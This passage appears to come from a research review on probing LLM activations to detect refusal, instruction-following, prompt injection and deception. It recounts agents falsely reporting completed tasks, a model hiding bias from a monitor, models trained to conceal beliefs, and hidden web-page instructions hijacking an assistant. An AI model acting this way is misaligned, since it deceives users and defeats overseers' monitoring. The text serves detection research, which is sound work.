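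A high score only predicts the effect of a small change, so the researchers added the high-scoring features to the layer 5 activations and ran the model. They did this only at the prompt's tokens, not while the model wrote its reply. On the hugging request, these features raised $R$ much more than randomly chosen ones did. $R$ peaked when the amount added was about the feature's natural maximum. The gradient could not have predicted this peak because it treats the effect as linear.

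They also had to read the replies, because they had picked these features for raising $R$. The model did refuse, and the reasons it gave fitted the added feature. With the infectious disease feature, for example, it declined the laboratory request, citing the risk of creating a dangerous pathogen. The researchers had chosen the cause of each refusal themselves, and the wording changed with it. This makes the wording stronger evidence about the cause than it usually is, since models often invent reasons for a refusal after the fact.

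The main limitation is that the researchers used only three prompts, which they wrote by hand to lie near the border between refusing and complying and described as very cherry-picked. They thought the method was sensitive to phrasing, and found that the features it gave were harder to interpret for prompts further from the border. They also didn't report how often a rise in $R$ came with a refusal across a large set of prompts, which is the figure an evaluator would need. The project is good evidence that $R$ can guide a search for the causes of a refusal, but it gives little information about how accurately $R$ would grade refusals.

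### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

A direction that comes from harmful and harmless prompts might detect whether the model considers the request harmful rather than whether it has decided to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two using harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They compared the activations for these cases with those for ordinary refusals and ordinary answers, both at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template's fixed markers.

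| Request and behaviour | Nearest group at the last token of the instruction | Nearest group at the last token of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted | Harmful, refused | Harmless, accepted |
| Harmless, refused | Harmless, accepted | Harmful, refused |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but a few tokens later they grouped by whether the model was about to refuse. An evaluator who takes the difference between the same two averages can therefore get either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction, depending on which token the activations come from.

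Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so that test can't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to each request. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request about making a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No". In an example from their conference slides, the model normally answers "Certainly" for a request about making a bomb, but adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No". If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should have made "Certainly" more likely.

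This leaves open whether the refusal direction represents a decision to decline or just a tendency to use negative words. A "No" here directly answers the question, so the model isn't refusing anything. A reader raised this point under *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, an online summary of the work. The researchers replied that the "refusal rate" in this experiment was the rate of "No" answers, and that the direction may act shallowly, by prompting refusal words. They also expected the steered model to sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No" if it weren't instructed to answer "Certainly" or "No".

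The two directions also have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that just before the reply, activations in each of four models vary in only about 8 to 15 independent ways, far fewer than at tokens that carry the content of the request. Directions for content and directions for the decision therefore tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. The question about harm is better evidence because it shows that the two directions have different effects.

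Harm can still be a major cause of the decision to refuse. Reblitz-Richardson swapped parts of the activations between matched requests in OLMo-3-7B and found that refusal responded to a single harm direction but hardly at all to other moral content. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal seemed to depend on moral content more broadly. So the refusal and harmfulness readings will often rise together, though how closely will probably vary between models.

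When the two readings differ, the harmfulness reading can catch requests that the refusal reading misses. Zhao and colleagues classified requests by whether their activations at the end of the instruction lay closer to the harmful or the harmless group. This method was 75% accurate on persuasion jailbreaks with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for the safety classifier Llama Guard 3. The model often complied even when its activations lay closer to the harmful group, so a low refusal reading would have correctly indicated that it was not refusing. However, some jailbreaks may weaken the harmfulness signal too. *HARC* (2026) also found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks suppress both before the model starts to write.

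Probes for harmful requests also make many mistakes. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes on four models flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts at their default threshold. They also flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

### Different kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with harm. Joad and colleagues calculated a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of unclear requests, impossible tasks and harmless questions that sound dangerous. On Gemma-2-9B, two of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Sampling error can't explain these differences between directions, because directions estimated for the same kind of refusal from different small sets of prompts had average similarities of about 0.96 or more.

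Yet steering along any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect on how often the model refused. At the chosen strength, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that it should refuse, and 93% to 100% of those that it should answer. The directions differed mainly in the kind of refusal they produced. With the direction for requests that treat the model as human, Gemma cited its own limitations in every classified refusal. With the direction for unclear requests, it said in 76% of classified refusals that the request was hard to understand, and with the general safety direction it always cited harm or ethics. In the other two models, the kind of refusal matched the direction less closely. For example, the direction for requests that treat the model as human mostly made Qwen-7B refuse on safety grounds.

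*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports a similar result for two directions, one for questions the model can't answer and one for unsafe requests. Both generally raised the refusal rate, and the reason the model gave for refusing depended on which direction was used.

These directions are therefore close to interchangeable for making a model refuse, but not for measuring whether it is refusing. Suppose declining an unclear request moves a model's activations 10 units along the direction for unclear requests. If that direction has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the safety direction, the activations move only 5 units along the safety direction. A threshold set on refusals of dangerous requests could easily miss this refusal. An evaluator who wants to count all refusals needs several directions, or a probe trained on many kinds of refusal.

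It is less clear how well a safety direction detects refusals of harmless requests. In one analysis, Joad and colleagues took the difference between the model's mean activations on harmless requests it refused and on harmless requests it answered. This difference had a cosine similarity of about 0.10 with the direction for refusals of harmful requests, so projecting it onto that direction would keep only about a tenth of its length. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that activations for mistaken refusals overlapped with those for answered requests.

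Other results are more encouraging. In the table above, refused harmless requests look like other refusals at the last token of the prompt. Zhang and colleagues also reworded harmless prompts that their models tended to refuse, and found that larger drops in the reading went with larger drops in the refusal rate, with rank correlations from 0.31 to 0.80 across the eight models. The studies used different models, layers and ways of fitting the direction, any of which might explain the disagreement. Good results on dangerous requests may not carry over to mistaken refusals, so anyone who wants to measure mistaken refusals with a direction should test it on examples of them.

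### Whether the answer is safe

The best-supported use of the refusal direction is to predict, at the end of the prompt, whether the model is about to refuse on safety grounds. A different direction, read at the end of the user's instruction, has better support as a measure of whether the model represents the request as harmful. Neither reading can show that the answer is safe, because the model hasn't written it yet.

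Detecting a harmful answer seems to require a different probe from the refusal direction. *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (2026) trained probes to detect harmful output as seven models wrote their responses. The probes had AUROCs of at least 0.97. In six of the seven models, the probe's weights were almost perpendicular to the refusal direction (cosine similarities below 0.04), so the probes were relying on something else. They were less reliable on ten new jailbreak templates, where they caught 50% to 87.5% of harmful responses.

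Anyone who treated a refusal reading as a safety score would misjudge the same responses that the output measures got wrong. A high reading could correctly predict that the reply about breaking into a laboratory would start with "I cannot", but the rest of that reply was unsafe. A low reading would be correct for the reply about the flat Earth, since the model didn't refuse, but that answer was harmless.

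## Can a probe tell whether a model is following its instructions?

Detecting instruction-following is harder than detecting refusal, because refusal is one kind of behaviour and instructions can ask for almost anything, from a keyword in a CV to a warm-up that spares the user's knees. A single probe can work only if the model enters some common state whenever it complies, whatever the instruction. Otherwise, an evaluator needs a separate probe for each kind of instruction.

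Heo and colleagues looked for a common state using five types of instruction: include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word at least a given number of times, include a given number of placeholders in square brackets, and end with an exact phrase. They combined each type with the same 100 writing tasks, such as a CV or a joke about programmers, so that a probe couldn't do well just by recognising the task. A program then marked each reply as following or breaking its instruction.

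Researchers trained linear probes on four chat models, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Each probe read the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, halfway through the reply, or at the last token of the reply. In one test, they trained probes on 70 tasks and used them to predict whether the model would follow its instructions on the other 30. Both sets contained the same five instruction types. At the last token of the prompt, the AUROC was between 0.74 and 0.88. In the other test, they trained probes on four instruction types and predicted success on the fifth. The AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.56, close to chance.

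Heo and colleagues suggest that a model's internal state may indicate whether it will comply before it writes anything, although the signal differs for each type of instruction. But a probe could also score well just by detecting the type of instruction, because the models followed some types much more often than others. Llama-2-7B, for example, followed 79% of the instructions to include keywords but only 19% of the instructions to avoid them. Suppose a probe gave every "include" prompt the same high score and every "avoid" prompt the same low one. With 100 prompts of each type, there would be 98 successes and 102 failures, which can form 9,996 pairs. The success would have the higher score in 6,399 pairs and the same score in 3,198. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.80, even though the probe cannot tell which replies complied within either type.

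The middle column of figures below extends this calculation to all five types, using each model's success rates.

| Model | Probe on new tasks | Instruction type alone | Probe on a new instruction type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

The comparison assumes that the scores on new tasks pool all five types, which the paper implies but doesn't state. If they do, the probes did slightly worse than a rule that uses only the instruction type. If the probes had learned each type's success rate rather than compliance, that would explain why they failed on new types, and why they did no better at the end of the reply (0.72 to 0.86) than before it began. By the end, the model has either used the keywords or not, so a probe that tracked compliance should have done better.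 AUROCs within each instruction type would show whether the probes tracked compliance, but the published tables don't include them. The problem is close to aliasing, where two labels agree so well in the training data that nobody can tell which one the probe learned.

### What the direction does

Steering provides some evidence that the probe's direction does more than identify the instruction type. Adding the direction to the activations raised the four models' success rates by two to six percentage points, while adding random directions lowered them by two to eight. But Heo and colleagues also pushed two of the models the opposite way, which reduced success by only two or three points more than a random push did. They kept these pushes small to avoid spoiling the replies, so stronger pushes might have had a clearer effect. Still, the direction seems to have a weak influence on compliance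 at best.

Heo and colleagues also tried to find out what the direction represents. They made three versions of each of 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords, one with a more familiar task, one with an easier instruction and one with the request reworded. In both Llama-2 models, rewording shifted the activations more closely along the probe's direction than the other two changes did. They conclude that the wording of a prompt strongly affects whether a model follows it.

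That may be right, but this experiment only compared activations. It didn't test whether the rewordings that moved a prompt towards "success" also produced more compliant replies. Without that test, an evaluator can't rule out that the check could give different verdicts on two requests that mean the same thing and get equally good answers.

Newer models are much better at these instructions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues report in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* that advanced models are close to perfect on IFEval, the benchmark that supplied the five instruction types. A probe for a current model would therefore have few failures on simple instructions to learn from, although the paper also reports that this accuracy doesn't reliably carry over when users vary their phrasing.

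### Instructions that no program can check

For open-ended tasks, the probe's failure on new instruction types matters more than its exact AUROC on familiar ones. A program can already check for keywords, so a probe isn't needed there. It would be useful for an instruction like "avoid knee-intensive exercises", for which no program can supply labels. The probe could be trained on instructions that a program can check and then used on those it can't, but it failed an easier version of this test, in which it was trained on four simple instruction types and tested on a fifth.

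Heo and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on instructions to avoid certain keywords in CVs and nutrition advice could predict whether a model will follow an instruction to leave knee-intensive exercises out of a warm-up plan. The plan would be a new task, but the instruction would arguably also be a new type, since no list of words defines a knee-intensive exercise. The results on new tasks therefore don't support using the probe this way.

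Training on more types of instruction didn't help. In a follow-up with 23 instruction types in eight categories, each probe predicted success in a category missing from its training data. The average AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57 across the four models. Scores for single categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but there were only about 20 tasks per type, so the extremes mean little. The 0.94 was for Mistral-7B on an instruction about punctuation, which it followed 6% of the time, or in about one task.

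These results don't rule out a general state of compliance. The probes could have missed one if differences between instruction types dominated the training data. A fairer test would use as many successes as failures from each type, so that the type didn't predict the label. Until such a probe works on new types, an evaluator needs fresh labels for each new kind of instruction, probably from humans or an LLM judge. The probe may still save time or money, but it doesn't remove the need to grade open-ended text.

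Subtle failures are also hard to detect. In *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can estimate how likely a response is to follow its instruction. Existing methods performed poorly, particularly when the errors were subtle. Using the models' internal states helped somewhat but was still inadequate in harder cases. One harmful exercise among eleven sensible ones in a warm-up plan would probably count as a subtle error.

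### Noticing an inserted instruction, or acting on it

Probes score much higher on a related problem, in which the model has to follow only the user's instructions. Suppose the user with bad knees asks an assistant to find stretches online, and somebody has hidden a line in one of the web pages telling the assistant to recommend deep squats. This attack is called prompt injection. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) call it "task drift" when a model departs from the user's task because of an instruction in outside text.

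Their method compares the model's activations before and after it reads the outside text. They run the model on the user's request alone, then on the request together with the text, and save the activation at the last token each time. The activation delta is the difference:

$$\Delta=x_{\text{request + text}}-x_{\text{request}}.$$

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, the request alone might give $(2,\ 1)$, the request with a clean page $(2.2,\ 1.3)$ and the request with a tampered page $(2.1,\ 4)$. The deltas are $(0.2,\ 0.3)$ and $(0.1,\ 3)$. Subtracting the activation for the request alone removes much of what is specific to that request, so one probe can work for many requests.

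Abdelnabi and colleagues trained a logistic probe on the deltas. At the best layer, it separated clean from tampered text with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in each of six models. The test set included jailbreaks, harmful requests and coding tasks, none of which were in the training data. In most of their experiments, they put the input inside a template that asked the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, and read the activations just before it would have answered. On Mistral-7B, the probe did equally well without the template. The AUROC fell to 0.934 when they applied a probe for another model, without retraining, to a harder private dataset that included very long documents and text in several languages.

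Abdelnabi and colleagues made the tampered examples by adding instructions to ordinary passages, and labeled each example only by whether they had added one, so these scores don't measure whether the model obeyed the instruction. Because the label depends only on the text, a good text classifier should be able to predict it too. On the main test set, two commercial or openly available text classifiers had AUROCs of 0.988 and 0.974, compared with 0.996 for the probe.

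Abdelnabi and colleagues also tested whether the probe's reading depends on what the model does. They let the model reply to tampered text and had GPT-4 sort the replies by whether they carried out the inserted instruction, rejected it or didn't react to it. A second type of probe, which measures the distance between the activations before and after the outside text, gave similar average readings for all three groups. The researchers regard this as an advantage, because a security system can raise an alarm without predicting whether the attack will succeed. But if the same reading were used to test instruction-following, an assistant would fail even if it spotted the hidden line, rejected it and gave the user a safe set of stretches.

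The probe seems to detect more than certain words. In one test, the clean passages contained the same questions as the tampered ones, but as a natural part of the text ("you may be wondering: what's the capital of France?"). Probes on the early layers of Phi-3 did poorly at separating these from direct instructions, with AUROCs of about 0.6, but probes on later layers still scored about 0.99.

Another experiment suggests that the reading depends on how the model treats the text. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked Mixtral to summarise 1,000 old conversations between users and ChatGPT, which are full of requests that the model should not carry out. With a plain request for a summary, the average distance was 1.15, between the levels for clean text (0.55) and tampered text (1.57). When they emphatically told the model to ignore instructions in the conversations, the distance fell to 0.54. A detector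 of instructions in the text should have given the same reading both times, because the conversations were the same.

These findings are hard to reconcile completely. Perhaps the probe responds when the model treats a request as addressed to it, and the decision whether to obey comes later. This would resemble the difference between judging a request harmful and refusing it. But the summary experiment didn't measure whether the model obeyed fewer of the old requests when the distance fell, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is still unclear what the activations capture.

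### Is the state linear?

Both of these projects use linear probes, which assume that the relevant information lies along a direction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) found that this assumption holds for which instruction the model was given, but not for how that instruction affects the answer.

Bigoulaeva and colleagues gave OLMo-2 models simple tasks, such as naming an animal's typical colour or stating whether it can fly. They saved the activations at the last token of the instruction, then ran the model on the animal's name with a filler token in place of the instruction. When they inserted the saved activations at the filler token, the correct answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. The saved activations, which they call instruction vectors, therefore contained enough of the instruction to influence the answer.

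A linear probe identified the model's task from these activations with over 98% accuracy across many rewordings of each instruction. The same was true of base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. A probe's near-perfect accuracy at identifying an instruction is therefore poor evidence that the model will follow it.

The effect of the vectors was nonlinear, since inserting them at two layers together helped the correct answer more than the sum of the separate effects. If inserting them at layer 3 alone raised the answer's score by 1 and at layer 7 alone by 2, doing both might raise it by 5. Bigoulaeva and colleagues mainly measured the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which could produce this pattern by itself, because moving from second place to first adds 0.5 while moving from hundredth to tenth adds only 0.09. However, they saw the same pattern in the model's raw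 score for the answer, which doesn't have this problem.

A probe at one layer might therefore identify the instruction correctly but poorly estimate how strongly the instruction will affect the reply, since that also depends on other layers. Steering at a single layer could underestimate the effect for the same reason, which may partly explain why steering did so little in the experiments on keywords and placeholders.

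Bigoulaeva and colleagues also traced how information flows from the instruction to the answer in their 1B models. For different instructions, the models used mostly the same attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) in the early layers, but different heads in the later layers. If the later layers process each kind of instruction through different heads, they may not contain a single direction for compliance. But the models were small, and the instruction always came before the material it applied to. The answers were also very short, and longer replies may work differently.

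### Decodability and success in robots

Robots make it easier to compare what a model represents with what it does, because a simulator can check whether the robot picked up the right object. *Beyond Linear Decodability* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied world action models, which control a robot by predicting future video along with the robot's actions. These models often repeat what they learned to do in similar scenes instead of following a new instruction.

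Ji and colleagues built scenes with at least two objects that the robot could pick up, and wrote an instruction for each. The camera image was the same for every instruction in a scene. They trained linear probes to classify each image patch that showed an object as part of the requested object or of another one. A probe that ignored the instruction would get 50% on their accuracy measure, however well it recognised objects. This design rules out the sort of shortcut that may explain the results on keywords and placeholders.

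A model called OpenWAM was tested on 36 instructions before and after training on demonstrations in which the same scene called for different actions. After training, the average accuracy of probes for the requested object rose from 51.4% to 65.9%, and the robot's success rate at picking it up rose from 7.2% to 44.9%.

An evaluator, though, usually has one model and wants to know which instructions it will carry out, and the probes were much less informative about that. The rank correlation between probe accuracy and success was 0.32 in the original model and 0.33 in the retrained one. Neither was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with only 15 scenes. Combining the two models gives a correlation of 0.52, but partly because the retrained model scored higher on both measures. After adjusting for the model, Ji and colleagues estimated that an increase of one standard deviation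 in probe accuracy roughly triples the odds of success. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% confidence interval from almost no effect to a factor of more than eight.

Their explanation for the gap is that the instruction competes with the model's habits. Take a scene with two objects, A and B, and let $d_A$ be the activation for A minus the activation for B when the instruction asks for A. Let $d_B$ be the same difference when the instruction asks for B. Ji and colleagues split these differences into two parts:

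$$I=\tfrac12\,(d_A-d_B)\quad\text{and}\quad U=\tfrac12\,(d_A+d_B).$$

$I$ is the part that changes with the instruction, and $U$ is the part that stays the same, including the objects' appearance and any habitual preference for one of them. At one layer of the original OpenWAM, the average $I$ had a length of 3.4 and the average $U$ a length of 26.1. Adding 32 times $I$ to the activations for the requested object raised the success rate on a set of picking tasks from 3.8% to 53.0%. So the original model represented the instruction in a form that could control the robot, but the signal was usually too weak to change what the robot did.

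This is better evidence that the model uses the information than a probe's accuracy. It also shows how a check based on a probe could go wrong. With enough training data, the probe might reliably detect a weak signal and indicate that the model had registered the instruction, even though the robot reached for its usual object.

Ji and colleagues then trained models to make the requested object easier for a linear probe to decode. OpenWAM's success rate on a benchmark of unfamiliar instructions rose from 5.1% to 65.1%. At one layer, the length of $I$ grew to 14.1 while its direction changed little, so the training seems mainly to have strengthened an existing signal.

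The same training didn't always improve the result. Another model, LingBot-VA, became slightly less successful at picking up an object and putting it in a particular place, with its success rate falling from 14.4% to 13.2%. It put objects in the right place slightly more often, but the share of attempts in which it grasped the object properly fell from 95.2% to 64.4%. A probe that perfectly read where the robot was supposed to put the object would not have detected the failure to pick it up.

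## Can a probe tell whether a model is being deceptive?

Suppose the assistant helping the user with bad knees tries to open a physiotherapy website, gets an error message, and then says that it checked its warm-up plan against the site's advice. Anyone with access to the log can see that the claim is false. It is harder to establish whether the assistant deceived the user, because that depends on what the model believed and perhaps on what it was trying to achieve. Researchers could check a refusal probe's output against a careful reading of the text, but even a careful reading may not settle whether a response should be labeled deceptive.

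### What the probes detected

Most deception probes are trained on pairs like Bajwa and Poesio's, in which the same statement appears under an honest and a deceptive system prompt. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes of this kind on Gemma-2-9B, varying the two system prompts, the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the system prompts explained 71.0%. These percentages depend on the range of options tested, and the study tried only three layers on Gemma, but the wording of the prompts clearly matters a lot.

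Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intention to deceive, not the content of a statement. But the training labels recorded only which of two prompts the model had received, so a probe could learn anything that the prompts changed. The standard probe, which contrasts an honest person with a deceptive one, flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the system prompt told the model to speak for Boeing and protect the company's reputation. The standard probe flagged the model's truthful answer about problems with the 737 MAX as deceptive, while a probe trained with prompts about outright lies correctly scored it as honest.

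The researchers then wrote prompts for 16 types of deception, including exaggeration, evasion and concealment, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. These datasets define deception in different ways. In some, a reply counts as deceptive because the model was told to lie, and in others because the reply contradicts what the model said when it had no reason to lie.

The standard probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 across the ten datasets. The best single probe, which the researchers chose using samples from three of the datasets, had a mean of 0.721. Using the best type-specific probe for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797. On a dataset where the model tries to convince the user of something false, the standard probe already scored 0.984, so the gain was only 0.001. On a dataset where the model lies under pressure about facts it knows, the AUROC rose from 0.374 to 0.697.

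The 0.797 figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers picked each dataset's best probe after seeing the results. When they picked the best probe on half of a dataset and tested it on the other half, it ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. On artificial datasets that each contained one known type of deception, the probe for that type beat the standard probe in 12 of 16 cases but ranked in the top three in only eight. An evaluator who knows which type of deception to look for can therefore probably gain something from using the probe for that type, though less than the full 0.108.

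Training one probe on more varied prompts does not seem to be a substitute. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tried this on 31 models in *Did you lie?*. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Guessing gives 0.5. The median was 0.81 for the varied probe and 0.84 for the standard one.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) found similar differences between kinds of lie. On Mistral-Small-24B, one logistic probe's AUROC ranged from 0.84 on attempts to convince the user of something false to 0.13, far below chance, on false denials of knowledge. Probes trained on half of a dataset and tested on the other half scored between 0.82 and 1.00. So the activations usually contain enough information to reproduce a dataset's labels, but a probe trained on one dataset may fail on another. Some of the near-perfect probes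 may rely on quirks of the dataset they were trained on.

### False reports by agents

In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) based their labels on what a model did, not on what its system prompt told it to do. They gave nine models everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping and payment apps, and added pressure, such as a conflicting order from a superior or a tool that failed. An LLM judge then compared the model's report to the user with the record of what its tools had done. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its quota of email queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. The judge labelled this a falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts.

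The researchers trained a falsification probe on such labels and tested it on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a falsification. The probe's AUROC was 0.979. It caught all 37 falsifications at a 5% false positive rate, 21 (56.8%) at a 2% rate, and 7 (18.9%) at a 1% rate.

These false positive rates are per turn, while the catch rates are per run, and the benchmark's runs averaged 16 turns. The share of honest runs that the probe wrongly flags could therefore be higher than 2%. If the AUROC compares whole runs, it limits how much higher. At the 2% threshold, 43.2% of the falsifications score too low to be caught, so every wrongly flagged honest run outscores all of them. Only 2.1% of all pairs are in the wrong order, so the share of honest runs flagged can be at most

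$$\frac{0.021}{0.432}\approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%.

A more serious limitation is that the probe read the activations of a different model from the ones that wrote the reports. Zhang and colleagues fed the transcripts to GLM-4.7-Flash and read its activations, so the probe is in effect a judge that takes little compute. The result shows that GLM represents something that distinguishes false reports from accurate ones, perhaps because the transcript includes the tool output that contradicts the report, but it can't show that Gemini was in a deceptive state.

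The labels also don't establish intent. The judge's instructions excluded honest mistakes, but falsification required only a false claim and a record that contradicted it. For concealment and evasive wording, the judge also needed evidence that the agent already knew the relevant fact. A combined detector for all three had an AUROC of 0.943, but its test set contained only two more positive runs, so the score provides little evidence about how well it detects concealment and evasive wording.

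### Three reasons to doubt the labels

A label for false reports is enough for some purposes, but *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) concerns strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. Developers can measure a habit such as flattery in a model's behaviour and train against it. But a strategic deceiver might recognise the tests and behave well during them, so a detector that doesn't depend on behaviour would be very useful. Testing such a detector requires examples of both strategic deception and honesty, and Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have examples they can label with confidence.

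One problem is telling whether a model is deceiving strategically or responding by reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model that summarises loan applications for a second copy of itself, which reads only the summary and decides whether to grant the loan. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which the monitor did not catch. It may have planned to hide its reasons, or training may have made it harsher about some nationalities without any awareness of why. Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is likelier in such a narrow task, but say that confirming it would take further investigation. For example, researchers could change what the model believes about its audience and see whether the summaries change.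 Until someone does this, it is unclear whether a good detector of strategic deception should flag the summaries.

Role-play causes a different problem. A prompt in MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents beneath the White House. There has been an incident that only the agent knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied that they were, but it wrote the reply like a scene from a novel, describing its own rigid posture and fixed stare. MASK's procedure would label the reply dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But Gemini may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case it wasn't trying to deceive the user.

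To test this explanation, Smith and colleagues asked several models whether they would expect to see such prompts in real use. Most models judged most groups of MASK prompts much less plausible than prompts from real applications. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher. The questions may have prompted these guesses, so the guesses don't show what Gemini assumed while playing the agent.

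The remaining problem is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief by asking about it in a neutral setting, then count any later contradiction as a lie. Smith and colleagues used the system prompt to tell Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. By the usual method, Gemini would be counted as lying whenever it then said it was Qwen. But when they told it "You can stop roleplaying now" and asked about its identity, it generally still said it was Qwen. The same message almost always made it drop the characters from MASK. Smith and colleagues conclude that the prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its answer was honest.

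Gemini might instead have been following its system prompt strictly. Smith and colleagues doubt this, because Gemini readily gave up the identity when the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen". That comparison isn't conclusive, since an instruction to pretend implies that the pretence can end. But either explanation makes it risky to label the answer deception.

### Ways round the problem

The simplest response is to ignore motives and look for statements the model believes are false. It is easier to get a model to say something false than to deceive strategically. A detector for such statements could also help catch a strategic deceiver, because an evaluator could question the model afterwards and run the detector on its answers.

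Smith and colleagues reply that all three problems return in a new form. If training makes a model give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, the model may give them by reflex without treating them as false. It is unclear whether lines in a story count as falsehoods. And if Gemini believes that it is Qwen, it isn't knowingly saying something false when it says so. A model can also mislead without making a false statement. In *AgentDecept*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs a user wanted in a playlist but gave up on removing others after a notice threatened its future eligibility. It marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

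Labels can also come from the reasoning that many models write before they answer. If a model writes that it plans to mislead the user, the label is usually clear. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for current models, which struggle to carry out complex deceptions without writing their reasoning down. But if a model deceives without writing down its plan, the method labels the response honest. Every positive example would contain an explicit statement of the plan, so a detector that only recognised such statements would get a perfect score on these labels. Future models may also stop stating their plans in readable text. They might do more reasoning in each pass through the network, write in a code that a monitor can't read, or reason in activations instead of words.

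Researchers could also train a model to hold a known belief and then lie about it. Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about this approach, but they now think the original difficulties remain. Training a model to lie more often may only create a reflex. Researchers who try to implant a belief still have to check whether the model holds it, using much the same methods as for a model without this training. If the training also teaches the model to hide the belief, they can no longer check by asking. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect what a model does as well as what it says.

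Cooney and colleagues followed this suggestion. They trained models based on Qwen to believe that the user was female but to deny knowing the user's gender. When asked for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery, one of these models used feminine forms, although nothing in the sentence required them. On new questions where gender mattered only indirectly, the newer Qwen model showed the trained belief 78% of the time and the older one 60%. The researchers also kept only replies whose written reasoning showed the belief.

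The researchers trained 13 models with seven kinds of hidden behaviour, and the probes did much worse on them than on models that were only prompted to lie. The standard probe's median balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52. Another probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A poorly placed threshold accounts for part of the standard probe's fall, since its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. An LLM judge that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected replies whose reasoning revealed the belief.

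Training wasn't the only cause of the drop. The standard probe also performed at chance when a Qwen model without that training hid the user's gender because it was prompted to. The "did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 in that case, so training probably did make the lies harder for that probe to detect. These tests are better than earlier ones because Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that most existing models trained to deceive held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

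Researchers could instead study deception that arises naturally, particularly in agents. Deception is easier to catch in an agent than in a chatbot that only talks, because the agent's actions provide evidence of its beliefs. But Smith and colleagues expect natural cases to be at least as hard to label, because realistic settings allow more explanations for what a model did. Current models may also never deceive strategically in such settings. Smith and colleagues still recommend this work, since a detector for a specific harmful behaviour would be useful whatever its cause. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* is a fairly good example of this approach. Its tasks are artificial, but no prompt asked the agents to lie, and the judge could check their reports against a record.

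The remaining hope is that a probe trained on simple lies will also detect strategic ones. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can find out whether it does without trustworthy examples of strategic deception, though they don't claim that it will fail. A developer would need good evidence that the probe was reliable before taking a step as costly as pausing a model's deployment.

The available evidence on generalisation is discouraging even for ordinary lies. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a detector with an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter version. The test set mixed lies the model was instructed to tell with lies it told spontaneously. At the threshold in use, the detector flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger one, so nearly all of its apparent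 skill came from the instructed lies.

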